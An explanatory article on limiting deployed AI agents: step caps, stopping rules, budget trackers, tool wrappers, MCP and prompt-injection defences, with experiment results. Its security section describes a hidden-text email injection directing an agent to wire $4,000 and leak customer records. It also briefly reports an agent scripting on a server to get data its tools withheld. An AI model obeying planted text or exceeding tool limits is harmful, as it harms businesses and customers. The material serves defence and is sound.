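Here *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its patch later, and *δ* is the net share of later changes that would have turned a wrong patch into a right one. With the same model in SWE-agent, a fuller harness, the rule stopped 88% of runs, the agent would have changed its patch in 40% of those, and *δ* was 0.08. The product is a loss of 2.8 points, against a saving of 54%. In mini-SWE-agent, the agent would have changed its patch in only 10% of stopped runs, and the loss over all the recorded runs was 0.3 points.

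For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *δ* was negative because the model's later changes broke more patches than they repaired. Stopping the model early raised its solve rate by about one percentage point. A team can measure *r* and *u* from ordinary logs, but to find *δ* it needs to know which patches were correct.

The rule takes effect only when an agent runs the project's tests and sees them pass. In three of the model families in the study, at least one model did so in 6% of runs or fewer, so the rule almost never applied to those models. Passing tests are also weak proof that a patch is correct. About 30% of the patches that the rule would have submitted failed the benchmark's tests, though most of those runs would have failed without the rule too.

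The models were poor at deciding when to stop. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether it would submit after its first passing test, and the answer was yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In most cases where it continued, its patch was already correct. An instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed saved 8.4%. Training the model on examples of stopping at the right point saved more, an average of 30% over six training runs. The average loss was 1.2 points, with results ranging from a loss of 3.1 to a gain of 1.2.

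On the same recorded runs and with the same older scoring, the test-based rules saved about as much as the 75th-percentile cap or more, and they lost fewer tasks than a cap that submits nothing. But they can't replace a cap, because a run whose tests never pass would never end. Yang and colleagues calculated that perfect hindsight could have cut the cost of Qwen3.6-27B's runs in mini-SWE-agent by 75%. Nearly half of that saving would have come from abandoning, at the start, the 30% of runs that never succeeded. The test-based rules cannot identify those runs, so for now they have to be stopped crudely, with a step limit.

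### Showing the agent its budget

The countdown made agents finish sooner in Gao and Peng's experiment, but it can also make them work longer. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The harness allowed up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question but did not show the model these limits. On the BrowseComp benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged only 14 searches and between one and two page visits. It stopped because it concluded that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

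Raising the limit from ten uses of each tool to 100 improved this agent's accuracy only slightly, from 10.3% to 12.6% of questions answered correctly. Liu and colleagues then added a Budget Tracker, a short notice after each tool result showing the number of tool uses so far and the number remaining, along with advice on how to search with a large or small budget. With the tracker and a limit of ten, the agent answered 12.8% of the questions correctly at a cost of 6.8 cents per question, compared with 9.9 cents for the agent with a limit of 100 and no tracker.

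With a limit of 100, the tracker improved accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Some of the gains are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, but chance is unlikely to explain improvements in all nine cases. The advice may account for some of the improvement, since the researchers added it together with the count.

They also built a fuller system, BATS, which plans around the remaining budget and checks each proposed answer. If the answer fails the check, the agent either continues with its current approach or tries another. BATS nearly doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's BrowseComp score, from 12.6% to 24.6%. Part of the gain came from using the remaining budget for new attempts, even after an answer had passed the check. When BATS stopped at the first answer that passed, it scored 18.7%.

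A visible limit therefore affects both how many steps an agent can take and how much effort a task seems to deserve. With a countdown from 100 searches, a hard question seems to deserve more than 14, and with a countdown from 52 steps, it seems time to get on with the repair. Gao and Peng's extensions use this effect by showing a low number and keeping some steps in reserve. The harness still has to enforce the limit, since the models that Wu and colleagues tested often exceeded their limits.

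### What the coding results leave open

Nearly all of these experiments used programming tasks, which are unusually well suited to this kind of research. An agent can run a test and learn within seconds whether its change worked. Researchers can score thousands of patches automatically, and an unfinished patch does no harm. An agent that handles an insurance claim has no such test to show when it has finished, and it may already have sent a letter when it reaches its step limit. The only other experiments covered here used web search questions, each with a single answer that a program can also check.

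The tasks were also long. The caps in Gao and Peng's study ranged from 19 to about 66 steps, while most of the deployed agents in Pan and colleagues' survey hand over within ten. A cap of ten would have stopped almost every run in these experiments, but this doesn't show how a cap would affect an agent whose normal job takes four steps. It is unknown how many tasks the typical deployed agent fails to complete because of its limit.

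Even for code, tests miss some of the damage a cap might do. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents five requests in a row on the same project. By the fifth, agents had rewritten existing logic in 50.8% of these sequences, while the share of tests passed had hardly changed. They were also reading much less of the relevant existing code by then. An agent short of steps might well skip this reading first, and its solve rate would not show it. None of the cap experiments measured this.

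### Setting a cap from logged runs

A team can use the shop's method on its own logs. It first runs the agent on real tasks with only a spending limit and a very high step limit, so that few useful runs are cut short. For each run, it records the number of steps (in the unit the harness counts), the cost and whether the result was right. It can then test different caps against these records and choose the lowest one whose extra savings still exceed the cost of having people finish the lost tasks. The 75th percentile of step counts is a reasonable cap to try, but the right one depends on how often the longest quarter of runs succeeds.

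Testing a stopping rule on old runs takes far fewer tasks because the same runs are compared with and without the rule. Yang and colleagues estimate that detecting a two-point change in solve rate takes 56 tasks with recorded runs for their rule of stopping after two passes, but would take nearly 1,200 for a retrained agent, which requires new runs. Countdowns and extensions also change what the agent does, so a team has to test those on new runs.

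Estimating a high percentile of run length takes more data than estimating the median. With 100 logged runs, only five lie above the 95th percentile, and its true value could be anywhere between about the tenth-longest run and the second-longest. It's therefore safer to round up a cap set at that percentile. Kinds of task that differ much in length also need separate caps, because a single cap based on all the runs will be too tight for long tasks and too loose for short ones.

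Once a cap is in force, the logs no longer show how long the stopped runs would have been, so a team that recalculates the cap from completed runs alone will lower it each time. Suppose the first cap is the 75th percentile of run length. Recalculating that percentile from completed runs puts the new cap at the 56th percentile of the original lengths (0.75 × 0.75), and a second update puts it at the 42nd. The cap then stops 58% of runs, even though the agent and its tasks haven't changed.

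To avoid this, the team can let a random 5% of runs continue under the old high limit. It can also repeat a sample of stopped runs with twice the current limit, as Smékal did. If most of the repeated runs finish, the current limit is too low. If most run out of steps again, as the runs on the Codoku puzzles did, more steps are unlikely to help, and a person may as well take over at the current limit.

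A new model or harness requires a new measurement of steps per run. On the same tasks in mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.8-27B took about 32 steps per run and the older Qwen3.6-27B took about 51. In SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B took about 93. A limit of 60 steps chosen for the older model in mini-SWE-agent would rarely stop the newer model there, but it would probably stop most of the older model's runs in SWE-agent.

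## How a tool wrapper works and what it does to the agent's performance

A step limit treats every action alike, so a limit of ten allows an agent to read ten log files or send ten refunds to the wrong people. A tool wrapper lets the developer decide which operations the agent can request and what conditions must be met before each one runs. Only one of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had built wrapper APIs for its agent. The technique is simple, but its effect on the agent's performance is harder to predict.

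### A refund tool, step by step

Suppose the online shop has a second agent, which answers customers' complaints by chat and may refund small amounts. The shop takes payments through a company whose API has dozens of operations. These charge cards, issue refunds, send money to bank accounts, change where the shop's takings go and delete customer records. The agent needs only one of them, so the developer writes this function:

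```
function refund_order(order_id, amount, reason):
    if an argument has the wrong form:
        return refuse("Which argument is wrong and what it should be")

    order = shop.find_order(order_id)
    if order is missing or order.customer != chat.customer:
        return refuse("This customer has no order with that number")

    if amount > 50:
        return refuse("Refunds over $50 need a member of staff")
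    if amount > order.paid - order.refunded:
        return refuse("Amount exceeds what is left to refund")

    key = chat.case_number + order_id + amount
    result = payments.refund(order.payment, to_cents(amount), key, SECRET)

    write_log(chat, order_id, amount, reason, result)
    return short_summary(result)
```

A customer's mug arrives broken, and the model requests a refund of $18.50 on order 7302, with the reason "damaged". The model receives only the refund function's name, a short description and a list of its three arguments. It has no tool for charging a card or redirecting the shop's revenue, so it can't do either by mistake.

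The function first checks the form of the arguments. The order number must contain only digits, the amount must be positive, and the reason must come from a fixed list. The function takes the currency and the card from the original payment rather than from the agent, so the agent can't refund in the wrong currency or to a different card. Many payment APIs count in cents, so the function also converts the amount. This prevents the model from refunding a hundred times too much or too little by mixing up the units.

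Next, the function checks ownership by looking up the order and comparing its customer with the one logged in to the chat. The harness supplies the logged-in customer's identity, and the function has no argument that lets the model change it. If the model mistypes the order number and enters a stranger's, the function refuses the refund. The refusal is the same whether the order belongs to someone else or doesn't exist, so the agent can't reveal which order numbers are real.

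The $50 ceiling applies to each call, so it doesn't stop many small refunds from adding up. The second amount check prevents the agent from refunding more than the customer paid.

The function then adds the secret key that the payments company requires. The model never receives the key, so it can't repeat it in a reply or save it in a file. If the payments company can issue a key that works only for refunds, even a bug in the wrapper can't send money to a bank account.

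The other key in the code protects against paying twice, like the unique transfer number in the warehouse example. If the connection drops just after the payments company completes the refund, the model may try again, but the second request has the same key, so the company doesn't pay again. A new random key for every call would make the second attempt look like a new refund. But building the key from the case, the order and the amount can block a legitimate refund. If the customer bought two identical mugs and reports halfway through the chat that the second is also broken, the function treats the second $18.50 as a repeat. The developer could fix this by adding an argument for the item, but the model would then have one more thing to get right.

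The payments company's reply may have 30 fields, including fees, internal identifiers and part of the card number. The function returns one line with the amount and the date when the money should arrive. The agent can't disclose card details it never received, and the model has less text to process at every later step. Finally, the function logs the conversation, the arguments and the result. It also logs refusals, and the model can't edit the log.

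None of these checks verifies that the mug was broken. If the customer lies, the function still pays the right person the right amount. The agent still has to judge the complaint, but a wrong judgement costs at most $50 per call.

### Where the Model Context Protocol fits

Many developers connect tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that a server offers named tools and describes each tool's arguments, and that the model chooses when to call them. The harness fetches the list of tools for the model and passes the model's calls to the server. If the shop put `refund_order` on such a server, any harness that supports MCP could use it without custom code.

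MCP carries tool descriptions and calls, but the server's developer decides which tools to offer. To save time, a developer can generate one tool for every operation in the payments API and pass all the arguments straight through. The resulting dozens of tools look like wrappers, but they hide only the shop's key from the agent, which can still do anything the key permits, including sending money to bank accounts.

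Labels on an MCP tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive", don't restrict what the tool can do. They are hints, which a harness should distrust unless it trusts the server (Model Context Protocol, March 2026). A tool labeled "read-only" can still delete records if its code does so.

A July revision of the Model Context Protocol did make one useful control easier to build. A tool can now respond to a call by asking for confirmation, and the harness repeats the call with the user's answer attached, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The refund function could use this to ask the customer to confirm the amount before it pays. Refunds over $50 need approval from the shop's staff, so the developer would still need to send those requests to the right person.

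### Meta's A/B-testing agent

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent deployed at Meta that makes extensive use of this approach. The agent helps staff retrieve and check the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the outcomes. The model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, and ordinary code computes every number in the reports.

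In the first version, the agent wrote Python code to call Meta's systems, which was flexible but slow and used a lot of tokens. Malformed requests also failed only once the code was running. The team therefore moved most of the work to command-line tools that take fixed arguments and check each request before sending it. For example, if the agent asks for results from a date before the experiment began, the tool rejects the request before computing anything. Daley and colleagues accept that the narrower interface rules out some analyses, and they kept Python for unusual ones. Fetching and analysing results makes up 45% of the agent's use, so a few reliable commands cover much of the demand.

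A similar check applies to reports. The reporting tool produces a report only if every section has content and every table and figure refers to the output of an analysis tool. Otherwise the model has to repair the report. For the three most common types of report, sections written this way varied less from run to run than freely written ones, though consistent reports can still be wrong. The team also let the agent draft answers in a question-and-answer forum, without a template or any requirement to refer to tool output, and its accuracy dropped. The missing checks may well be the reason, but forum questions may also be harder. The paper gives no error rates for the Python and command-line versions, so it isn't clear how much the wrappers improved accuracy.

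Some mistakes passed every check. In several sessions, the agent suggested leaving out days with unfavourable results, which can make a chance difference look real. The tools would have computed the results for the remaining days correctly. A wrapper that checks one call at a time can't detect a misleading choice of calls, so the team now audits whole sessions for such choices.

The agent also did some of its most impressive work outside the prepared procedures. When asked about a metric that looked wrong, it wrote its own queries against the source data and found within ten minutes that the system double-counted the metric on days when experiment versions changed. It would probably have missed the cause if it had only had the fixed commands.

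### What a designed interface added in 2024

The Meta team built its tools partly to prevent errors, and an experiment from 2024 shows how much this could help the models of the time. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench. With an ordinary Linux shell, the model solved 11.0%. With commands designed for language models, it solved 18.0%. (The paper also reports a gain of 10.7 points, but that seems to compare the full system with a shell agent that had not seen a worked example.)

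The researchers then changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full set of commands | 18.0% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
| File viewer that shows 30 lines instead of 100 | 14.3% |
| File viewer that shows the whole file | 12.7% |

The editing command made the largest difference. It replaced a range of lines in one step and showed the result, while a shell edit often took several commands and gave no confirmation. The syntax check discarded edits that would have broken the program. This was useful because errors tended to lead to more errors. An attempt at an edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one failure.

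The smaller differences could be chance, since three points is only nine tasks. But the search results show that a badly designed tool can be worse than none. An agent that could see only one match at a time did worse than an agent with no search commands, because it tended to page through every match until it ran out of budget or context.

Models have improved a lot since then. They have solved more than 74% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified using mini-SWE-agent, which gives them only a shell. These tasks differ from the earlier ones, but current models clearly don't need a special command to edit a file.

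### The same agents with three sets of tools

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested whether the choice of tools still matters by running two coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each agent attempted every task three times with each of three sets of tools: its full default tools, a shell with some read-only tools, and only `execute_code`, which runs Python or shell code. There were 93 computation tasks, such as processing data, and 100 repairs to existing code from SWE-bench.

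The table compares `execute_code` with the cheaper of the other two sets, which was the shell for computation and the default tools for repairs.

| Task | Agent | Change in cost | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Claude Code | −24.6% | None |
| Computation | Codex | −6.7% (not significant) | +2.5 points |
| Code repair | Claude Code | +14.4% (not significant) | −1.7 points |
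| Code repair | Codex | −19.9% | +0.3 points |

None of the changes in pass rate is statistically significant. The tools affected the cost of the work much more than the agent's ability to do it.

The two agents differed on repairs because of how they worked with only `execute_code`. Claude Code had to write a small program for every edit, and its output grew by 40%. Most of its extra cost came from tasks it failed to solve with at least one set of tools. On tasks it usually solved with all three sets, it cost only 4.1% more. Codex combined several lookups into one script, which cut its tool calls from 22.9 to 17.1 per run, and it printed less unnecessary text. The researchers couldn't switch off Codex's editing tool, so its results depend on the model following an instruction not to use it. In the logs, the model almost never used the tool.

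This experiment provides little evidence about using wrappers to restrict an agent, because all three tool sets let it run any command. The sets changed only how the agent did its work. Even an agent whose only tool is `execute_code` can delete a database.

The form of a tool may matter more to small models. In *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors*, Shi, Pang and Li (2026) offered the same operations either as MCP tools or as typed commands. In a simulated household, Qwen3-14B scored 20.1% with the tools and 56.7% with the commands. On a simulated shopping site, it scored 64.4% with the tools and 59.5% with the commands. Because the better form differed between the two tasks, a team using a small model should test both on its own work.

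### When the tools don't cover the work

Restricting what an agent can do affects its performance much more than changing how it does it. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 729 office tasks in three business systems (ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext). One agent used publicly available MCP servers, with 7 to 83 tools per system. Another had a terminal and could call the systems' APIs directly. A third had a single tool that could send any request to the API. The table gives each agent's completion rate and average cost per task.

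| Access | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made MCP tools | 32.9%, $0.51 | 39.2%, $0.58 |
| Terminal | 72.7%, $0.56 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| One general API tool | 73.5%, $0.15 | 79.2%, $0.25 |

Both models completed about twice as many tasks with one general tool as with the ready-made tool sets. Missing tools explain much of the gap. The server had no suitable tool for 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks. One task was to order an iPad, but the server had no tool for placing orders, so the agent opened a support ticket instead.

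Even on tasks that the tools could in principle handle, Sonnet completed 51.6% with the tools and 72.7% with the terminal. Some tools left out fields that a task required. A tool for creating an incident report, for example, might accept a handful of fields where the API accepts dozens. Agents using the tools came closest to the terminal's results on ERPNext, which had only seven tools, because those seven could create, read and update any type of record.

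The ready-made tools also failed to restrict the agent. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the agent needed data that none of its tools provided, so it used one of them to create a script on the server and got the data that way. A set of narrow tools restricts an agent very little if one of them can run code.

This is strong evidence against giving an agent general-purpose tools and hoping that they cover the job, but weaker evidence against a wrapper like `refund_order`. Bechard and colleagues deliberately used the public servers without adapting them, and their tasks, though mostly simple, were of 143 types. A refund agent does one known job, so its developer can write down every operation it needs. The scoring also favoured open access, because it checked that the agent had made the requested change but not that it had left everything else alone. However, in a separate audit, the researchers found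 that unintended changes were rare with both kinds of access.

Wrappers seem to help weaker models more. When Qwen-3.6-27B replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the terminal agent's success rate fell from 77.5% to 54.5%, while the rate with MCP tools fell only from 37.1% to 31.9%. A smaller model has more trouble working out how to format a request to an unfamiliar API, and a wrapper does this for it. The smaller model still completed more tasks with the terminal than with MCP tools.

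### Guidance and restriction

The software company Vercel had a similar experience with an agent that answers employees' questions about company data. *We removed 80% of our agent's tools* describes how the team replaced 17 specialised tools, which searched the data catalogue, planned queries and checked syntax, with two general ones that ran shell commands in a sandbox and queried the database. On five test questions, correct answers rose from four to five, average time fell from 275 seconds to 77, and the average number of steps fell from 12 to seven. Five questions are far too few to show that accuracy improved. The drop in time is more convincing, although Vercel sells the sandbox it used. The team also says the change worked only because the data was already clearly documented.

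Another page from Vercel explains that the agent still queries the company's data through a read-only connection, which prevents it from changing the data. The 17 tools had mostly helped the model write good queries, so once it could do that without help, Vercel could remove the tools and keep the read-only restriction.

The same distinction explains much of the apparent conflict between these studies. SWE-agent's editing command helped a weak model do something it was already allowed to do, and better models need less of that help. The $50 ceiling is just as useful with a better model, because it limits what a mistake can cost. A developer can therefore test each part of a wrapper separately and remove any guidance that no longer improves results, while keeping the limits whatever the tests show.

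Notes can sometimes provide a wrapper's guidance without blocking any of the agent's actions. Bechard and colleagues let the terminal agent save notes on what it had learned, such as which fields had misleading names. On ServiceNow, this cut the average cost per task by 44% and raised the success rate by 3.4 points. Because notes don't restrict the agent, they can replace only the wrapper's helpful guidance.

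### How tools change the length and cost of a run

A good wrapper can save steps by combining operations. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, a guide from September 2025, advises developers not to wrap each API operation in a separate tool. For example, it suggests replacing separate tools for a customer's details, transactions and notes with one that returns all the relevant information. For the refund agent, this turns three steps into one. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the chance of completing this stage without an error rises from 94% to 98%. Under a ten-step limit, the agent also has nine steps left for the rest of the task instead of seven.

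The guide also recommends returning names instead of long identifiers, which models tend to confuse, and leaving out fields that the agent doesn't need. In one example, shortening a tool's result cut it from 206 tokens to 72. Small details in a tool's description can matter too. Anthropic's developers noticed that Claude kept adding "2025" to its web searches, which made the results worse, and fixed this by rewriting the description. The advice comes from Anthropic's tests of its own tools, and the company recommends that developers run similar tests on theirs.

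More general tools can also save steps. Suppose the shop has to change the delivery date on 40 orders. An agent with a tool that updates one order at a time needs 40 calls, while an agent with a terminal can write a loop and run it in one step. But a mistake in the loop could put the wrong date on all 40 orders. A wrapper that accepts a list of up to 40 orders and checks each one would save most of the calls without giving the agent a terminal.

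Large sets of tools add cost in another way, because the harness normally sends every tool's description to the model at every step. If 44 tools have descriptions of 300 tokens each, the model reads 264,000 tokens of descriptions over a 20-step run. At the prices used earlier, that costs 79 cents without caching and 11 cents with it. The description of a single refund tool would cost less than two cents either way.

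Other differences between harnesses can be much larger. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had seven harnesses perform the same six operations on a code repository. The typical number of input tokens varied by a factor of 20 across harnesses. In 13 direct comparisons, using GitHub's 44 MCP tools took 0.43 to 29 times as many tokens as using the command line, with a median of 0.93. So the tool descriptions took up space, but they did not typically make a run use more tokens.

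One harness, Hermes, let the model look up the descriptions of GitHub's tools when it needed them. Its successful runs used about a third as many tokens as those of the four harnesses that sent all 44 descriptions every time. Alier Forment and colleagues caution that Hermes differs from the others in many ways. Hermes also used few tokens without MCP tools, so looking up descriptions on demand may explain little of the difference.

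### Errors the agent can't see

A wrapper can hide the information an agent needs to recover from an error. Suppose the payments company refuses a refund because the customer's card account has closed, and its reply says that the shop must use a bank transfer. If the wrapper shortens this to "refund failed", the ambiguous error can start a runaway loop. With the full message, the agent could pass the case to staff straight away.

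In the iPad task, the terminal agent made several bad requests, but it could read the errors and changed its requests until one worked. An agent that uses a wrapper gets only the errors the developer chose to pass on. The developer can translate common errors into instructions, such as "This card is closed. Hand the case to staff." For unforeseen errors, the wrapper can return the payments company's error code and log the full reply, which keeps private details out of the chat.

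The tools won't cover every request. A customer may ask the shop to split a refund between two cards, which `refund_order` can't do. A tool that hands the case to a person, along with the reason, prevents the agent from improvising. The developer can also use the log of these handovers to see which operation to add next.

### Keeping a wrapper working

Wrappers need maintenance because the systems on both sides of them change. If the payments company adds a new status for refunds under review, the wrapper may report these refunds as failures until someone updates it. An agent that calls the API directly could read the new status and might well understand it.

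A better model can also make a wrapper out of date. The Vercel team had to readjust its tools after every model update and add a patch for every unusual case, and it eventually spent more time on the tools and prompts than on improving the agent. This is one company's account, and none of these studies measured maintenance in hours or money. The amount of maintenance probably depends mainly on the number of tools, which is another reason to write only the ones the job needs.

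The connecting standard, MCP, also changes. Its July 2026 revision removed sessions, which servers could use to remember information between calls (Model Context Protocol, 2026, list of changes). A server that needs to remember something now gives the model a reference, called a handle, to include as an ordinary argument in later calls. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the standard, tells developers that they are responsible for checking who owns a handle and when it expires. If the shop's server used a handle to identify the customer in `refund_order` and accepted whatever handle the model sent, the model could refund another customer's order by mistake. To prevent this, the server has to check the handle against the customer's login.

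A broken wrapper can also be mistaken for a poor agent. In one configuration that Alier Forment and colleagues tested, a mistake in a settings file caused GitHub to reject every call from the MCP server. The run's records showed normal-looking tool calls, an ordinary cost and a partly finished task, but no error. The only clue was in the agent's closing message. After the researchers corrected the setting, the same configuration completed the task in all three attempts. If they had not read that message, they would have blamed MCP for the failure.

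Tests with simulated tools won't find this kind of fault, because a simulated payments system accepts the wrapper's requests even after the real one has changed. Meta's team uses simulated tools in its daily tests so that changes in live data don't affect the results. That is sensible for testing the model, but the wrapper needs a separate test against the real API. Many payments companies offer a test mode that moves no money, so the shop could run two refunds there every day, one for $5 that should succeed and one for $51 that the wrapper should refuse.

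## What the controls stop, and fail to stop, in security

The refund function's checks catch honest mistakes and also limit what an attacker can do with the agent. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for applications that give a model enough power to do damage if its output is wrong, whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary error. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the previous edition of OWASP's list of risks, gives three causes: the agent has functions its job doesn't need, its functions have more permissions in other systems than they need, or it can take damaging actions without anyone's approval.

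Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 edition of OWASP's top ten risks for LLM applications. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by a company that sells security testing, reports that a vote among practitioners counted for three quarters of the ranking and a record of 7,714 incidents for one quarter. The two agreed about excessive agency but not about prompt injection. Voters put injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on the incident record alone. OWASP attributes the difference to companies' existing defenses against injection. That is plausible but hard to test, because the incidents came from public vulnerability databases, which probably miss most attacks on a company's own agent. The edition advises designing systems on the assumption that the model will be fooled, so that nothing important breaks when it is.

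### One email, two sets of tools

Suppose the shop's support agent also answers email. An attacker buys a $48 lamp and writes to complain that it arrived late. Below the complaint, the attacker adds a fake notice from the shop's finance department, in white text that a person wouldn't see, with instructions to send $4,000 in overdue compensation to a specified bank account and to reply with a list of recent customers. The harness passes the whole email to the model, which treats the notice as a genuine instruction.

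If the agent has access to the payments company's full API and an ordinary email account, it requests a transfer of $4,000 to the attacker's account. The request is correctly formatted and the shop's key permits transfers, so the payments company sends the money. The agent then requests the customer records, which the same key lets it read, and emails them to the attacker. The attack takes three calls, none of which produces an error.

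Now suppose the agent has only four narrow tools, which look up an order, refund an order, reply to the sender and hand the case to staff. The harness identifies the customer by the sender address that the email system has verified, since anyone can type any name into an email. The model still acts on the fake notice, but it has no tool for a bank transfer. It can instead request a $4,000 refund, which the function refuses because the amount is over $50. If it tries again with $48, the refund goes through because the attacker did pay $48 for the lamp, and the money returns to the card used to buy it. The lookup tool returns only the sender's own orders, so the agent has no customer list to send.

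The attacker ends up with a free lamp, which a false claim that it arrived broken could also have achieved without hidden text. The wrapper did not stop the model from being deceived, but it limited the loss to $48 instead of $4,000 and the customer records.

OWASP's entry has a similar example, an assistant that only has to summarise incoming email but whose plug-in can also send messages. The developer can fix this by using a plug-in that only reads, using a login that only permits reading, or having the user press "send" on every message. Any one of these would stop a planted instruction from forwarding the user's mail. It makes sense to use more than one, so that a read-only login still blocks sending if the plug-in has a mistake.

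Some of the attack can still get through the narrow tools. The agent might promise the customer $4,000 in its reply, or copy the fake notice into the case it hands to staff. An employee, or another agent with more powerful tools, might then trust the notice because it came from the shop's own system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines the danger of a planted instruction passing from one agent to another. The handover tool can reduce the risk by showing the customer's words separately and labelling them as the customer's.

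### Designs that assume the model will be deceived

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build an agent whose model may follow instructions planted in the text it reads. All six follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

The strictest design is a fixed menu. The model reads a request and picks from a few prepared actions, such as sending the customer a link to their last order, but never sees the result. Text planted in the order data therefore can't influence the model. The customer's own message might lead the model to pick the wrong action, but every action on the menu is safe. However, the agent can't handle requests the developer didn't foresee.

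In another control, the model plans its tool calls after reading the user's request but before reading anything else, and the harness refuses any call that isn't in the plan. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The plan is to read the file and make one payment, so text planted in the file can't add a second payment or an email. But the account number comes from the file, so an attacker who has altered the bill can still redirect the planned payment to their own account.

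Another design gives the tools to a privileged model that never sees outside text, and has a quarantined model with no tools read that text instead. When an email arrives, the quarantined model finds the order number and the harness stores it under a label. The privileged model can then request a lookup of the labelled order without seeing the number. Planted text can make the quarantined model return the wrong number, but can't make it request a tool call.

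The separation is stronger when the quarantined model can return very little. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an agent has to collect this month's invoices from a large set of files. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice, so a malicious file can at most be wrongly counted as one.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, adds policies that ordinary code enforces outside the model. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model writes its plan as a short program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks each value the agent handles, and checks the values against the policies before every tool call. For the altered bill, a policy could block any payment to an account number that came only from a file.

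*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) checks the values in an agent's tool calls without fixing its plan. The developer first lists the arguments through which an attacker could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. At the start of each task, a model that sees only trusted information decides where each of these values may come from. The options include the user's request, a sender whom the user named and the email system has verified, and records that outsiders can't edit. The agent can then read anything and change its plan. When it tries to send data or change something, ordinary code looks for the proposed value in the permitted sources and blocks the call if the value isn't there.

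The bank account in the fake finance notice would fail this check however cleverly the attacker worded the notice. But the check doesn't establish whether a permitted source is honest. If an employee asks the agent to pay whatever account a supplier gives in an email, the agent will pay it, even if the supplier is a fraud.

### What these designs cost in completed tasks

An agent that refuses every request is perfectly secure, so a defence's attack figures mean little without its completion rate. Both figures depend heavily on the tasks, as results for a simple defence called a tool filter show. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's request and chooses which tools the agent will have. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates the filter's results from published runs of GPT-4o on 76 tasks from AgentDojo,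 a widely used benchmark of simulated office work with planted instructions. With the filter, 6.5% of attacks succeeded. Hiding unneeded tools did not reduce completion on these tasks: when there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% with the filter and 67.1% without any defence. A classifier that looks for planted instructions allowed slightly more attacks, 7.9%, and cut completion to 42.1%.

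However, AgentDojo's tasks are easy to plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through, and introduced a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, which is a legitimate instruction in outside text. The new tasks take 7.1 steps on average, so most would fit within the common ten-step limit. The table gives results for GPT-4o, with completion measured without an attack.

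| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 38% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as untrusted | 55% | 28% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspected injections | 10% | 2% |
| Tool filter | Chooses tools before the run | 8% | 4% |
| Progent | Updates the permitted tools during the run | 7% | 2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes a program before the run | 0% | 0% |
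| DRIFT | Plans first, then checks departures from the plan | 30% | 1% |

The tool filter completed only five of the 60 tasks because it removed tools that seemed unnecessary at the start but were essential later. PIGuard had trouble distinguishing genuine instructions, such as the login notice, from attacks. Progent can change the agent's permissions during a task, but with more than 30 tools it did not reliably set them correctly, and by the later steps it had often blocked almost everything useful.

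CaMeL's zero reflects the choice of tasks. CaMeL prevents outside text from adding steps, and every task in AgentDyn needs a step that the agent can find only in outside text. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes this as a limit of any design that separates reading from acting, since the model that decides what to do can't see the instructions in outside text. On AgentDojo, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL is much more secure than the tool filter, with a comparatively small loss in completed tasks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, concludes that most defences can't support tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads.

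A team considering a fixed plan therefore needs to know how many of its tasks can be planned from the request alone. If nearly all of the shop's emails ask for a refund or a delivery date, a fixed plan may limit the agent very little. It would limit an agent that investigates server faults far more, because each result determines where to look next.

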